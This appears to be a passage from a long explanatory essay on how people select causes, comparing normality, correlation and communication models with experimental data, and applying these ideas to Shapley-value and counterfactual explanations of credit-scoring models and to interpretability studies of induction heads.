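- Sugar, for Diane: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

We can think of the formula as describing someone who imagines many mornings. In those without cream, she checks whether Cooper needed it, and in those with cream, she checks whether it would have been enough. Cream is rare, so she mostly imagines mornings without it and notices that Cooper needed it. Sugar is common, so she mostly imagines mornings with it and notices that it is seldom enough for Cooper but always enough for Diane.

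The probabilities in the formula stand for how readily people imagine something. Icard and colleagues think this depends on what ought to happen as well as what usually happens, which allows them to treat a broken rule like a rare event. In earlier studies, people who had to think of alternatives tended to mention good ones as well as likely ones. But Icard and colleagues did not test whether people imagine a series of cases, and they point out that the formula could be right even if people don't.

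The model's main success is that it predicted the reversal, in which people see an abnormal cause as *less* of a cause when either cause alone would have been enough. As far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had considered this possibility before. They derived it from the formula and then confirmed it in two experiments.

The formula also implies that the normality of one cause matters more when the other cause is abnormal. If the kitchen always had sugar, for example, the cream would get a strength of 1 for Cooper however common it was. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found this kind of interaction both for moral norms (1,000 participants) and for norms about how things should function (3,000 participants).

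### Correlating causes with effects

*When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020) suggests that causal judgements are for finding "portable" causes, which would also produce the effect in other circumstances. To find out how portable the cream is, we imagine many mornings, change whether there is cream on each, and see whether Cooper's mood changes. It changes whenever there is sugar, so the cream's average effect is 0.9. Changing the sugar affects his mood only when there is cream, so the sugar's average effect is 0.1.

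Quillien then multiplies each average by the standard deviation of the cause divided by that of the effect, so that the result doesn't depend on the units of measurement. This gives about 0.94 for the cream and 0.10 for the sugar. For Diane, the figures are reversed.

When nothing influences both the cause and the effect, the result is the correlation between them. Cooper is happy on 90 of the 100 mornings with cream and on none of the others, so his mood correlates strongly with cream. It correlates only weakly with sugar, because he is happy on just 90 of the 900 mornings with sugar.

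This version of the model leaves out what happened this morning. Quillien and Lucas added it, using an existing theory of how people answer questions like "If Alice had drawn a black ball, would she have lost?" On this theory, people imagine each cause as it actually was with probability *s*, and otherwise imagine it present or absent at random, according to how common it is. In Quillien and Lucas's own experiments, an *s* of 0.73 fitted best. Since there was cream this morning, people would imagine cream with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.76, and sugar with probability 0.97.

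For Cooper, the correlations become 0.95 for cream and 0.28 for sugar. For Diane, they become 0.14 and 0.49. The reversal is now weaker than the original preference. This agrees with the results of Morris and colleagues' casino game, where a draw's own rarity mattered about half as much when either ball was enough.

Correlation alone cannot handle cases where Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Over many imagined throws, Billy's throwing is also correlated with the bottle breaking, so his throw is counted as partly responsible, as Quillien concedes. Quillien and Lucas avoid the problem by assuming that people have already worked out which events were causes, which excludes Billy's throw.

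### Choosing what to tell a listener

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* adds a speaker and a listener. Suppose Bob is new to the office. He knows how often the kitchen has cream and sugar, and that it had both this morning, but he doesn't know what Cooper likes. He thinks it equally likely that Cooper needs only cream, only sugar, both, or either. He asks Alice why Cooper is happy.

The model assumes that someone who asks such a question generally wants to know how to change things, and represents this as a game. Bob picks one ingredient. On each of a series of typical mornings, he scores a point if adding or removing that ingredient would change Cooper's mood.

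If Alice says "because of the cream", Bob can rule out that Cooper needs only sugar. Cream is now the better choice, so he picks it. If she says "because of the sugar", he picks sugar. Alice knows that Cooper needs both, so she can work out that picking cream would score on the 900 mornings with sugar, while picking sugar would score on only the 100 mornings with cream. She therefore cites the cream. If Bob had asked about Diane, picking cream would score on the 100 mornings without sugar, and picking sugar on the 900 mornings without cream, so Alice would cite the sugar.

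A listener who follows this reasoning can learn more than the speaker says. When Alice cites the rare ingredient, Bob can infer that the effect probably needed both ingredients, because she would have cited the common one if either alone had been enough. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Kirfel and colleagues found in 2022 that people draw such inferences. If people know which cause is normal, they can infer from the explanation whether the effect needed both causes. They can also infer which cause is normal if they already know what the effect needed.

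This table gives each model's scores for the coffee example. Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| | Cream, for Cooper | Sugar, for Cooper | Cream, for Diane | Sugar, for Diane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the witness | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correlation, using frequencies alone | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
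| Correlation, staying near what happened | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Listener's average score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

### Where the predictions part

All the models favour the cream for Cooper, and all but the witness model favour the sugar for Diane. To choose between them, we need finer measurements or more complicated cases.

The casino game tested many probabilities, so it provides finer measurements. Suppose Joe needs both a green and a blue ball, and half the balls in the second box are blue. As the share of green balls in the first box rises from 80% to 100%, the necessity–sufficiency score for drawing green falls from 0.6 to 0.5, at the same gentle rate as before, while the correlation falls from 0.41 towards zero. People's ratings also dropped sharply once every ball in that box was green, as the correlation model predicts.

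When either ball is enough, the necessity–sufficiency score for green does not depend on how common blue is. The correlation is lower when blue is common, and people's ratings were lower too. But Quillien notes that this effect on ratings was weak and came mostly from cases where the blue draw was certain.

Quillien compared the models' predictions with people's average ratings in this game. When Joe needed both balls, the versions of the models that weigh the green ball's score against the blue ball's had correlations with the ratings of 0.89 for Quillien's model, 0.79 for the necessity–sufficiency model and 0.61 for the witness model. When either ball was enough, the first two models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.64, and the witness model did worse.

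The casino game tests the communication model only indirectly, because nobody in it was explaining anything to a listener. However, the listener's score in that model equals ΔP, an older measure of causal strength that Quillien also tested. ΔP did as well as the necessity–sufficiency model in both versions of the game.

Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine older data sets, including people's ratings of how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused him to become president. Both the correlation model and the necessity–sufficiency model fitted these data well, so the researchers designed games with more than two causes.

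In one of these, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two urns rarely give a coloured ball (10%) and two usually do (90%). The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. This makes the first half of the necessity–sufficiency formula zero, and that model favours the common draws. The correlation model favours the rare draws, because a draw from a rare urn decides about 75% of all games, compared with 16% for a draw from a common urn. Participants also favoured the rare draws, rating them 6.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.35 for the common ones. The sample was small (37 people).

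In another experiment, Quillien and Lucas used the same rules and urns (5%, 50% and 95%) as Konuk and colleagues' later game, and people likewise favoured the 50% draw when all three balls were coloured. A second group saw a game with the same rules in which the 95% urn had unexpectedly given a black ball. This group rated the 5% draw higher than the 50% draw, by 7.65 to 6.36. Only the outcome had changed, so people must consider what actually happened as well as what usually happens.

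In a third experiment, the player needed at least one orange ball and at least one purple ball, and there were two purple urns, one generous and one stingy. This table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings in the two three-urn experiments:

| | 5%, 50% and 95% urns | Orange and purple urns |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, staying near what happened | 0.99 | 0.80 |
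| Correlation, using frequencies alone | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Each figure is based on only five average ratings, and Quillien and Lucas chose the value of *s* partly to fit these same data. In the orange and purple game, the two leading models fit the individual ratings almost equally well. The evidence that people imagine alternatives close to what happened is therefore stronger than the evidence that they then work out a correlation.

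The correlation rule also predicts which pair of draws people favoured in Konuk and colleagues' experiment, although it was built for other games. If we treat each pair as a single cause and use the frequencies alone, the pair from the 50% and 95% urns has a correlation of 0.95 with winning, while neither of the other pairs exceeds 0.23.

In most of these games, the causes act directly and guarantee the result. In 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested a more realistic situation, in which causes only made their effects more likely and some acted through others. They asked people which cause was responsible and how things might have gone differently. Their new model, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as leading alternatives, so it is still unclear which model is best.

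The communication model's predictions should differ from the other models' when a speaker knows what the listener plans to do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* describes a thatched house that catches fire during a drought. Alice is explaining the fire to Bob, who is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. She should cite the thatch even if every house in the area has it and droughts are rare, because the drought has no bearing on his decision. The other models would give the thatch the same score whoever asked. An experiment could test this by changing only what people know about the listener's plans.

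### Whether the preference is rational

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that naming a cause helps us identify what we should change. This seems right in the coffee example. If we want Cooper to be happy and can guarantee only one ingredient, guaranteeing cream will work nine times in ten, and guaranteeing sugar only one time in ten.

But the abnormal cause has this advantage only when we want to bring the effect about. Changing the cream affects Cooper's mood on 900 mornings, and on 810 of them it makes him happy. If we want to prevent his happiness, removing the sugar works just as well as removing the cream. When people explain accidents and missing pens, they usually want to prevent them, so it is not obvious why they should prefer the abnormal cause.

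People may select abnormal causes because rare things take less effort to remove. To stop Cooper from ever being happy, we would have to remove cream on 100 mornings or sugar on 900. This is a good reason to look at rare causes first, but none of the four models includes the effort of intervening.

When the 95% urn gave a black ball, people cited the 5% draw, although the 50% draw would again be the most likely to decide the next game. If causal judgements are meant to help us in future, they seem to depend too much on what has just happened. In everyday life, though, an accident often reveals a problem that will persist, such as a worn brake. A habit of focusing on what actually happened could therefore be sensible in general but mislead us about urns, where each draw is independent of the last.

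The preference for abnormal causes is easier to defend if the purpose is to inform someone, because listeners usually know about the normal causes already. But participants in these experiments already know everything relevant, and most of them are not explaining anything to anyone. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* suggests that they imagine talking to a listener who wants to change things. This is possible, but the ratings alone do not show that they do this.

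Others think the preference is a bias. On one view, people exaggerate a rule-breaker's part in what happened because they want to blame that person. This does not easily explain why breaking a rule can also make someone seem less of a cause. Icard and colleagues asked 426 people about stories in which Billy either broke a rule or did nothing wrong. When the outcome needed both Billy and Suzy, people agreed more that Billy caused it if he had broken a rule (5.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.37). When either person was enough, they agreed less if he had broken a rule (3.25, compared with 4.18).

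People rated Billy higher when he had permission than when he broke the rule, although Suzy would have brought about the outcome anyway in both cases. A defender of the blame theory therefore can't explain his lower rating by saying that his offence did no harm. Blame may still have some influence, because breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by less when the outcome was good. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit.

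Perhaps people cite abnormal causes simply because the normal alternative is easy to imagine, as norm theory holds. This is compatible with the models, most of which describe what people do with the alternatives they imagine. Icard and colleagues chose their formula because it seemed a natural way for the mind to work, and did not claim that it measures causal strength itself. Quillien started from a useful purpose and arrived at a formula that gives similar answers in simple cases. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit to people's ratings whether the preference serves that purpose or is a by-product of how imagination works.

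The influence of rules weakens the purely predictive defence. In the pen story, professors keep taking pens despite repeated reminders. Someone who readily imagines the professor leaving the pens alone is imagining what ought to happen, not what is likely to happen. That may help to decide who should change their behaviour, but it is a poor guide to whether another reminder would work.

Quillien has pointed out another drawback, as Medical Xpress (2020) reports. A strong feeling that oxygen doesn't matter could lead people to ignore it, even though they have to consider it to understand how fire works. The same could happen with causes we can do something about, such as smoking in Rose's imagined population where everyone smokes. Smoking would not vary there, so it could not correlate with lung cancer among alternatives drawn from what usually happens.

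## Machine-learning explanations that rest on statistical associations

A bank refuses Nadia a loan because a machine-learning model gave her a risk score of 2, and the bank turns down anyone who scores above 1.5. When she asks for an explanation, the bank replies, "We refuse most applicants like you." Nadia might have wanted to know any of three things:

- Why did the model give her this score?
- Why does the model follow the rule that produced the score?
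- Why does that rule hold in the world, if people like her really do default more often?

If the model calculates Nadia's score from her debts alone, her debts explain the score, because smaller debts would have lowered it. The loans used to train the model explain why it scores people by their debts. Whatever makes indebted people miss their repayments explains why scoring by debts works. The bank's reply includes none of these explanations. The model would have given Nadia the same score if nobody else had ever applied, and the bank could keep refusing people like her even if all of them would have repaid.

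Some models do compare an applicant with other people. A *nearest-neighbour* model finds the past borrowers who most resemble Nadia and scores her by how many of them defaulted. Their defaults are a cause of her score, just as other students' marks are a cause of a student's mark when the examiner grades on a curve. To explain her score this way, the bank would have to cite those defaults and the method, but in its reply it cites only its own refusals.

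Karimi (2026), in *Position*, similarly sorts requests for explanation into questions about the data, the model and the decision. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world behind the data, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Karimi argues that all these questions need a causal model, and offers a proof. In the proof, however, an answer is accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. Someone who thinks a description can fully answer some of the questions will not accept that definition.

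### How Shapley values divide up a score

People often explain a model's output by *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed. The best-known numbers of this kind are *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the model's average output, which is what we would expect if we knew nothing about the applicant.
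2. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and note how much each one changes the output we expect.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes for each input.

The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output.

The difficult part is deciding what output to expect while some inputs are hidden. *Conditional* Shapley values fill in the hidden inputs with values that usually go with the known ones. *Interventional* (or *marginal*) Shapley values fill them in with values from the whole population, whatever the known ones are.

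The bank's form records Nadia's debts (x1) and her monthly outgoings (x2). Each is on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both follow the normal curve, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Nadia is at 2 on both. The score is simply x1, so the model ignores her outgoings. By the formula for regression to the mean, people whose outgoings are at 2 have average debts of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. These are the scores we should expect at each stage:

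| What we know about Nadia | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Her debts | 2 | 2 |
| Her outgoings | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the conditional version, if we reveal her debts first, they add 2 and her outgoings add nothing. If we reveal her outgoings first, they add 1.6 and her debts add the remaining 0.4. On average, her debts contribute 1.2 and her outgoings 0.8, although the model does not use her outgoings. In the interventional version, her outgoings add nothing in either order, so her debts contribute 2 and her outgoings 0.

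Nadia can use the interventional values to answer her question about her score, because they measure how the output depends on what someone enters in each box of the form. The conditional values measure how much each fact would help someone predict the score. A clerk who could see only Nadia's outgoings would be right to expect a high score, just as a sailor who sees the barometer fall is right to expect a storm. But her debts screen off her outgoings from the score, so by Salmon's rule the outgoings have no explanatory value. Their conditional value is 0.8 only because half of the orders reveal them before the debts.

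### The dispute over the two versions

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values for explaining models in 2017, defined them conditionally. They used interventional values as an approximation because conditional ones are hard to calculate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional values were the right ones to use. In their example, two inputs are always equal and the model ignores one of them. Conditional values give the ignored input half the credit.

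Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real debts from the figure that goes into the model. Changing the figure for Nadia's debts does not change the figure for her outgoings, however closely her actual debts and outgoings are related. So we can calculate interventional values without knowing what causes what in real life.

The main objection to interventional values is that calculating them combines inputs that never occur together. To work out what Nadia's debts contribute, we have to imagine someone with her debts and almost no outgoings, even though repaying those debts would count as an outgoing. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating conditional values, points out that a model's output for such implausible people has little practical relevance. These combinations do no harm when the score is just x1, but a complicated model may give odd outputs for combinations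 that were not in its training data. The objection is a good reason to be careful about which changes we imagine, but it does not show that an input the model ignores helped to produce the score.

Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software calculates the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. They think the question of which of two attribution methods is correct is "usually ill-posed", which seems right unless someone has said what they want to know, as Nadia has.

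In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already suggested choosing the type of Shapley value by purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending website would default, then ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and reset them to the average one by one, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model like theirs an input's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting it changes the prediction.

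The law can also settle which question a lender has to answer. In the United States, Regulation B governs the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that those reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. If Nadia's bank told her that her outgoings contributed 0.8 to her score, it would be citing a factor that its model never scored.

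### Changing the form and changing the applicant

Nadia may care less about the form than about what in her life led to the refusal. She may have borrowed to cover high outgoings, her outgoings may be high because they include debt repayments, or a new baby may have raised both her debts and her outgoings. The correlation between debt and outgoings could be 0.8 in all three cases, and both versions of her Shapley values would stay the same.

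Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a version that depends on which of these stories is true. It fills in the hidden inputs by asking what they would be if someone changed the known ones in real life. If outgoings affect debts, setting someone's outgoings to 2 raises their expected debts to 1.6. If debts affect outgoings, or something else affects both, it leaves their expected debts at 0. For Nadia, the contributions are:

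| | Debts | Outgoings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal, if outgoings affect debts | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal, if debts affect outgoings | 2 | 0 |
| Causal, if something else affects both | 2 | 0 |

When her outgoings affect her debts, the causal version gives the outgoings 0.8 because they act on the score through the debts. Heskes and colleagues also describe a variant that always reveals a cause before its effects, which would give her outgoings 1.6 and her debts 0.4. They suggest that this variant may be closer to how people assign credit in a chain of events, where people tend to pick the root cause.

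The difference matters if Nadia wants to apply again. If each extra unit of outgoings adds 0.8 units of debt, cutting her outgoings to the average would eventually reduce her debts from 2 to 0.4, and the bank would give her the loan. If the baby explains both her outgoings and her debts, cutting her outgoings would not reduce her debts, and the bank would refuse her again. The conditional values assign 0.8 to her outgoings in either case, so she cannot use them to work out whether to cut her outgoings.

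### Where the model's rule comes from

Shapley values of any kind start from the model's rule and don't explain why the model follows it. To explain that, we have to look at how its developers trained it. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training examples, so the examples are among the causes of the rule. We can apply the interventionist test by changing features of the examples and retraining the model to see which features mattered.

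Suppose a model adds a penalty to any application that comes through a certain broker. An interventional attribution can correctly show that the broker's name raised an applicant's score without showing why the model penalises the broker. Perhaps many of the broker's clients in the training data worked at a factory that closed, and the model's inputs did not include their jobs. The penalty is then a *shortcut*, a rule that worked on the training data because of an association that may not hold elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the penalty should disappear when the developers remove the factory's workers from the data and retrain the model.

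### Testing the mechanism inside a model

We can also ask which parts of the trained model carry out the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort the possible answers by type. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces the steps inside the model that lead from input to output. A *statistically relevant* explanation instead cites anything that changes the probability of the output, as in Salmon's early theory. *Telic* explanations cite a purpose, and *nomological* ones cite a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations that are also falsifiable. They do not suggest that other kinds of explanation are useless.

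They also set out, following Jacqueline Harding, what it takes for activity inside a model to represent something. Suppose researchers can work out an applicant's sex from the activity inside a credit model. This shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to remove the information and see whether the model did its job less well. They should also be able to make the model treat a woman's application as a man's by copying in activity from a man's application.

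Research on language models shows how an explanation based mainly on associations can go wrong. These models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*. A popular explanation was based on *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads appear during training at about the same time as models get better at using context. They also found that small models got worse at using context when these heads were removed.

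Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact summary of the task. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, switching heads off by replacing each head's output with its average. Switching off induction heads did more harm than switching off random heads, as the popular explanation predicts. But heads that score highly as one kind tend to score highly as the other, so this experiment had disabled some of both functions.

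They therefore repeated the intervention while leaving the strongest function vector heads alone. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function vector heads while leaving the strongest induction heads alone still made the models much less accurate. The original intervention was not surgical enough, because it changed the result partly by a different route.

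The older explanation was partly right, because it was meant to explain something different. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word or word fragment of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on that measure in all but the smaller models. They also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they speculate that copying helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. If so, induction heads may help explain how a large model acquired in-context learning, even if they explain little about how it does a task once trained.

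Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, intervened on the training data by mixing short random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, into the ordinary text used to train models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. This reliably increased the activity of induction heads, so the data help explain that activity. But the models did not reliably get better at learning from examples. On a set of simple tasks, the best of the largest models was one trained on ordinary text alone.

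Induction heads still mattered in these models, since removing the top 2 per cent in each layer did more harm than removing random heads. The harm was greatest in the models that had seen only ordinary text, so researchers cannot tell from a mechanism's activity how much a model relies on it. Yin and Steinhardt found that switching off induction heads did about as little harm as switching off random ones, but only in models with more than a billion parameters. Sabry and Belz trained no model larger than that, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

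### Why the rule holds in the world

Even a complete account of how a model works may not explain why its rule is accurate. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, and neither affects the other. On the paper's figures, a patient with a reading of 130 who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate has a more than 99 per cent chance of having diabetes. The chance falls below 0.1 per cent if the patient ate 100 grams, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading.

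An accurate model should therefore lower its estimate of the risk when a patient has eaten more. Conditional Shapley values correctly reflect this, but a reader who takes them as facts about health might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Interventional values could lead to the same mistake, because the model uses the information about breakfast. Holding fixed something that both breakfast and diabetes affect has made them correlated, as with the school that admitted only musicians and mathematicians.

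Martin and Haufe's own version of Shapley values avoids this by treating the glucose level as if someone had set it by hand. Breakfast then gets no credit, which is correct if we are asking about diabetes. But their method works only if we already know which variables affect which others. It would also give the wrong answer if a doctor asked why the model gave a particular patient a low score.

Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug so that 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional value found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, which seemed to show that conditional values are a good guide to the world. They are useful for choosing which genes to test. But they found more of the 40 because they share credit among correlated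 genes, so they can't show which gene in a group affects the response.

The way people collect data can also create a rule. In *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*, Greenland (2021) argues that even a purely descriptive statistic needs a causal account of how the data came about. For example, a poll can mislead if the same characteristics affect how people vote and whether they answer the poll. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that lenders face a similar problem, because they usually find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person.

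Suppose a bank's staff approved people with low incomes only if they knew those people were careful with money. Low-income borrowers may then default less often than the bank's other borrowers, and a model trained on these loans may favour applicants with low incomes. The staff's choices explain the association between low income and fewer defaults. If the bank replaced its staff with the model, it would start lending to people with low incomes who were not careful, and the association would no longer hold.

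### When an association is enough

People who check models often do not need to know why an association holds. A regulator who wants to know whether a model uses postcodes can change the postcode on many applications and see whether the scores change, without knowing why people in some postcodes default more often. Interventional Shapley values can also show whether the model uses postcodes, provided the regulator looks at more than one applicant, because in a simple model an input gets a value of zero whenever it is average, even if the model gives it a lot of weight.

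This check still relies on one causal fact, that the input affects the output. For other purposes, an association is enough. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from people's age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it still received credit in the conditional values because it is correlated with the other inputs. A bank could use the same method to test whether a model's scores vary with applicants' ethnicity even when ethnicity is not an input. Chen and colleagues admit that simpler measures of correlation would also reveal this.

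Associations are also enough to work out how much a fact tells us about someone's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of applicants whose chance of default is 10 per cent, judging by everything except their use of credit cards. If learning about the cards raises it to 20 per cent, the odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Lenders can use this figure even if card use is only a symptom of some other trouble. Sudjianto and Burakov say that such a figure is not a reason for refusing someone credit.

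An association is not enough for someone who wants to change the result or rely on the rule in new circumstances. Nadia needs to know whether cutting her outgoings would reduce her debts. A bank that wants to use the model in another town needs to know whether the model's rules depend on a factory closure in the first town.

Explanations that rest on statistical associations may not be enough for someone who has to decide whether the model is right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate than seeing no explanation, but several made the reviewers more confident. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent. Accuracy may not have reliably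 improved because the reviewers had to judge whether a case was really risky. Shapley values can show which inputs raised the model's score, but they can do so accurately even when the model gives an honest customer a high score.

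## Unusual features in machine-learning explanations

Another bank uses a model in which a higher score is better. The model takes 0.5 off an applicant's score for each missed payment and adds 0.05 for each £1,000 of income. Omar has missed three payments and earns £30,000, and the bank has refused him a loan.

When a model simply adds up its inputs like this, a feature's interventional share of the score is its weight times its distance from the average of some reference group, the *baseline*. Here are Omar's shares against two baselines, with invented averages:

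| | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | £30,000 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.2 | £30,000 |
| **Omar's share against all applicants** | −0.5 × 2.8 = −1.4 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| Average of refused applicants | 2.5 | £24,000 |
| **Omar's share against refused applicants** | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.05 × 6 = +0.3 |

Compared with all applicants, Omar has a low score entirely because of his missed payments. His income is average, so its share is zero. Compared with other refused applicants, his missed payments are hardly unusual, and his income helps him slightly more than they hurt him. The model is the same in both comparisons, and one fewer missed payment would still raise his score by 0.5.

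The baseline therefore works as a norm. The explanation leaves out Omar's income, which is average, for much the same reason that an explanation of a fire leaves out oxygen. But an average is a crude norm. If half of the applicants had missed no payments and the other half had missed six, an applicant who had missed three would be unlike everyone else, yet his missed payments would get a share of zero because three is the average.

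Many models respond to combinations of inputs instead of adding them up. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed that interventional Shapley values for such models are averages of comparisons with single reference cases. For example, Cooper needs both cream and sugar to enjoy his coffee. On 81% of mornings his office has only sugar, so compared with those mornings the cream gets all the credit. Sugar gets all the credit compared with the 1% of mornings when there is only cream, and they share it equally compared with the 9% when there is neither. The cream's Shapley value is therefore 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855, and the sugar's is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055.

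These Shapley values match people's preference for the rare cause. But for Diane, who needs only cream or sugar, both get 0.045, whereas people tend to favour the sugar. Halpern and Hitchcock's model also fails to account for this preference.

### Choosing the comparison

Merrick and Taly base their advice about baselines on norm theory, which holds that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind. They think the person who wants the explanation should choose the baseline, and that programmers should stop treating the choice as a technical detail. If a student asks why grading software gave her essay a B+, for example, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

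Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the website Lending Club will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. When they compared this applicant with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each got a share of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, those features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. They had set the model to accept only 15% of applications, so most applicants were also refused, and these features did little to set this applicant apart from them. The change was modest, and the number of recently opened accounts had by far the largest share in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

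*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) more or less assumes that anyone who asks about a prediction has a contrasting outcome in mind, and it proposes choosing the reference group to fit that outcome. Van Bouwel and Weber would disagree with the assumption, since they think people sometimes ask out of curiosity. Even people who have a contrasting outcome in mind often don't mention it.

Miller proposed using typical cases as the default foils, and illustrates the idea in *Contrastive explanation* (2021) with Hesslow's example of a barn that burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay. Most barns contain oxygen and dry hay and have no sprinklers, so the cigarette distinguishes this barn from a normal one. A typical case is also a reasonable guess at what a user expected, because people tend to ask for explanations when a system does something that looks wrong, as *Explaining Explanations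 in AI* (2018) points out.

The guess can still be wrong. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture as a crow. The beak and feathers stand out compared with a typical picture. But a user who wonders why the bird isn't a magpie can already see that it is a bird, and needs to hear about its colour. Miller also describes doctors in intensive care who wanted to compare their patient with earlier patients who had similar symptoms, whatever the diagnosis. A comparison with a typical patient would not have helped them.

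Software could try to work out the foil, as people do. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that people infer it from which alternatives come to stand out once the questioner knows the outcome. It also raises the possibility that explainers favour foils for which they have a good answer. A bank could easily do the same by comparing every applicant with whichever group it has the best data on.

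### Explanations that change a feature

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Suppose Omar is one point short of qualifying for a loan. He would have qualified if he had missed one payment instead of three, or if he had earned £50,000 instead of £30,000. The first change replaces an unusual value with a normal one, and the second does the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky's skiing comparison suggests that people would find the first change more natural.

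Most methods for generating these explanations look for the smallest change, or for a change to as few features as possible, without considering which values are unusual. Whether two missed payments are a smaller change than £20,000 depends on how we scale the two features.

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, built a method around unusual values. Their model forecast monthly sales for shops belonging to the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize. When a forecast was badly wrong, the method listed the five most important features, the shop's value for each, and the range that would have led to a reasonable forecast. In one case, the shop had spent 18,161 on advertising, and the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322. An ordinary list of important features did not help explain the errors, because mostly the same features ranked highest whether the forecast was good or bad.

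The study tested the explanations on 75 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw the explanations answered 81.1% of questions about the model correctly, such as whether a given forecast would be badly wrong. They agreed more strongly that they understood the model's large errors than the 31 who saw no explanation, but did not report greater trust in it. Because the comparison group saw no explanation, the study can't show that unusual features explain errors better than other features would.

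Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing theories of explanation in *iLLuMinaTE*. They used language models to turn attributions from a model of student performance into written feedback, with each prompt following a different theory. The prompt based on Hilton and Slugoski's work asked for causes that were abnormal, recent and within the student's control. When 114 university students chose among sets of four explanations, they preferred one of the theory-based explanations to the standard kind 89.52% of the time.

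That figure is less impressive than it looks. Three of the four explanations in each set were theory-based, so students choosing at random would have picked one 75% of the time. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between theories. They seem to have liked clear, practical feedback, but showed no sign of liking it more when it cited abnormal causes.

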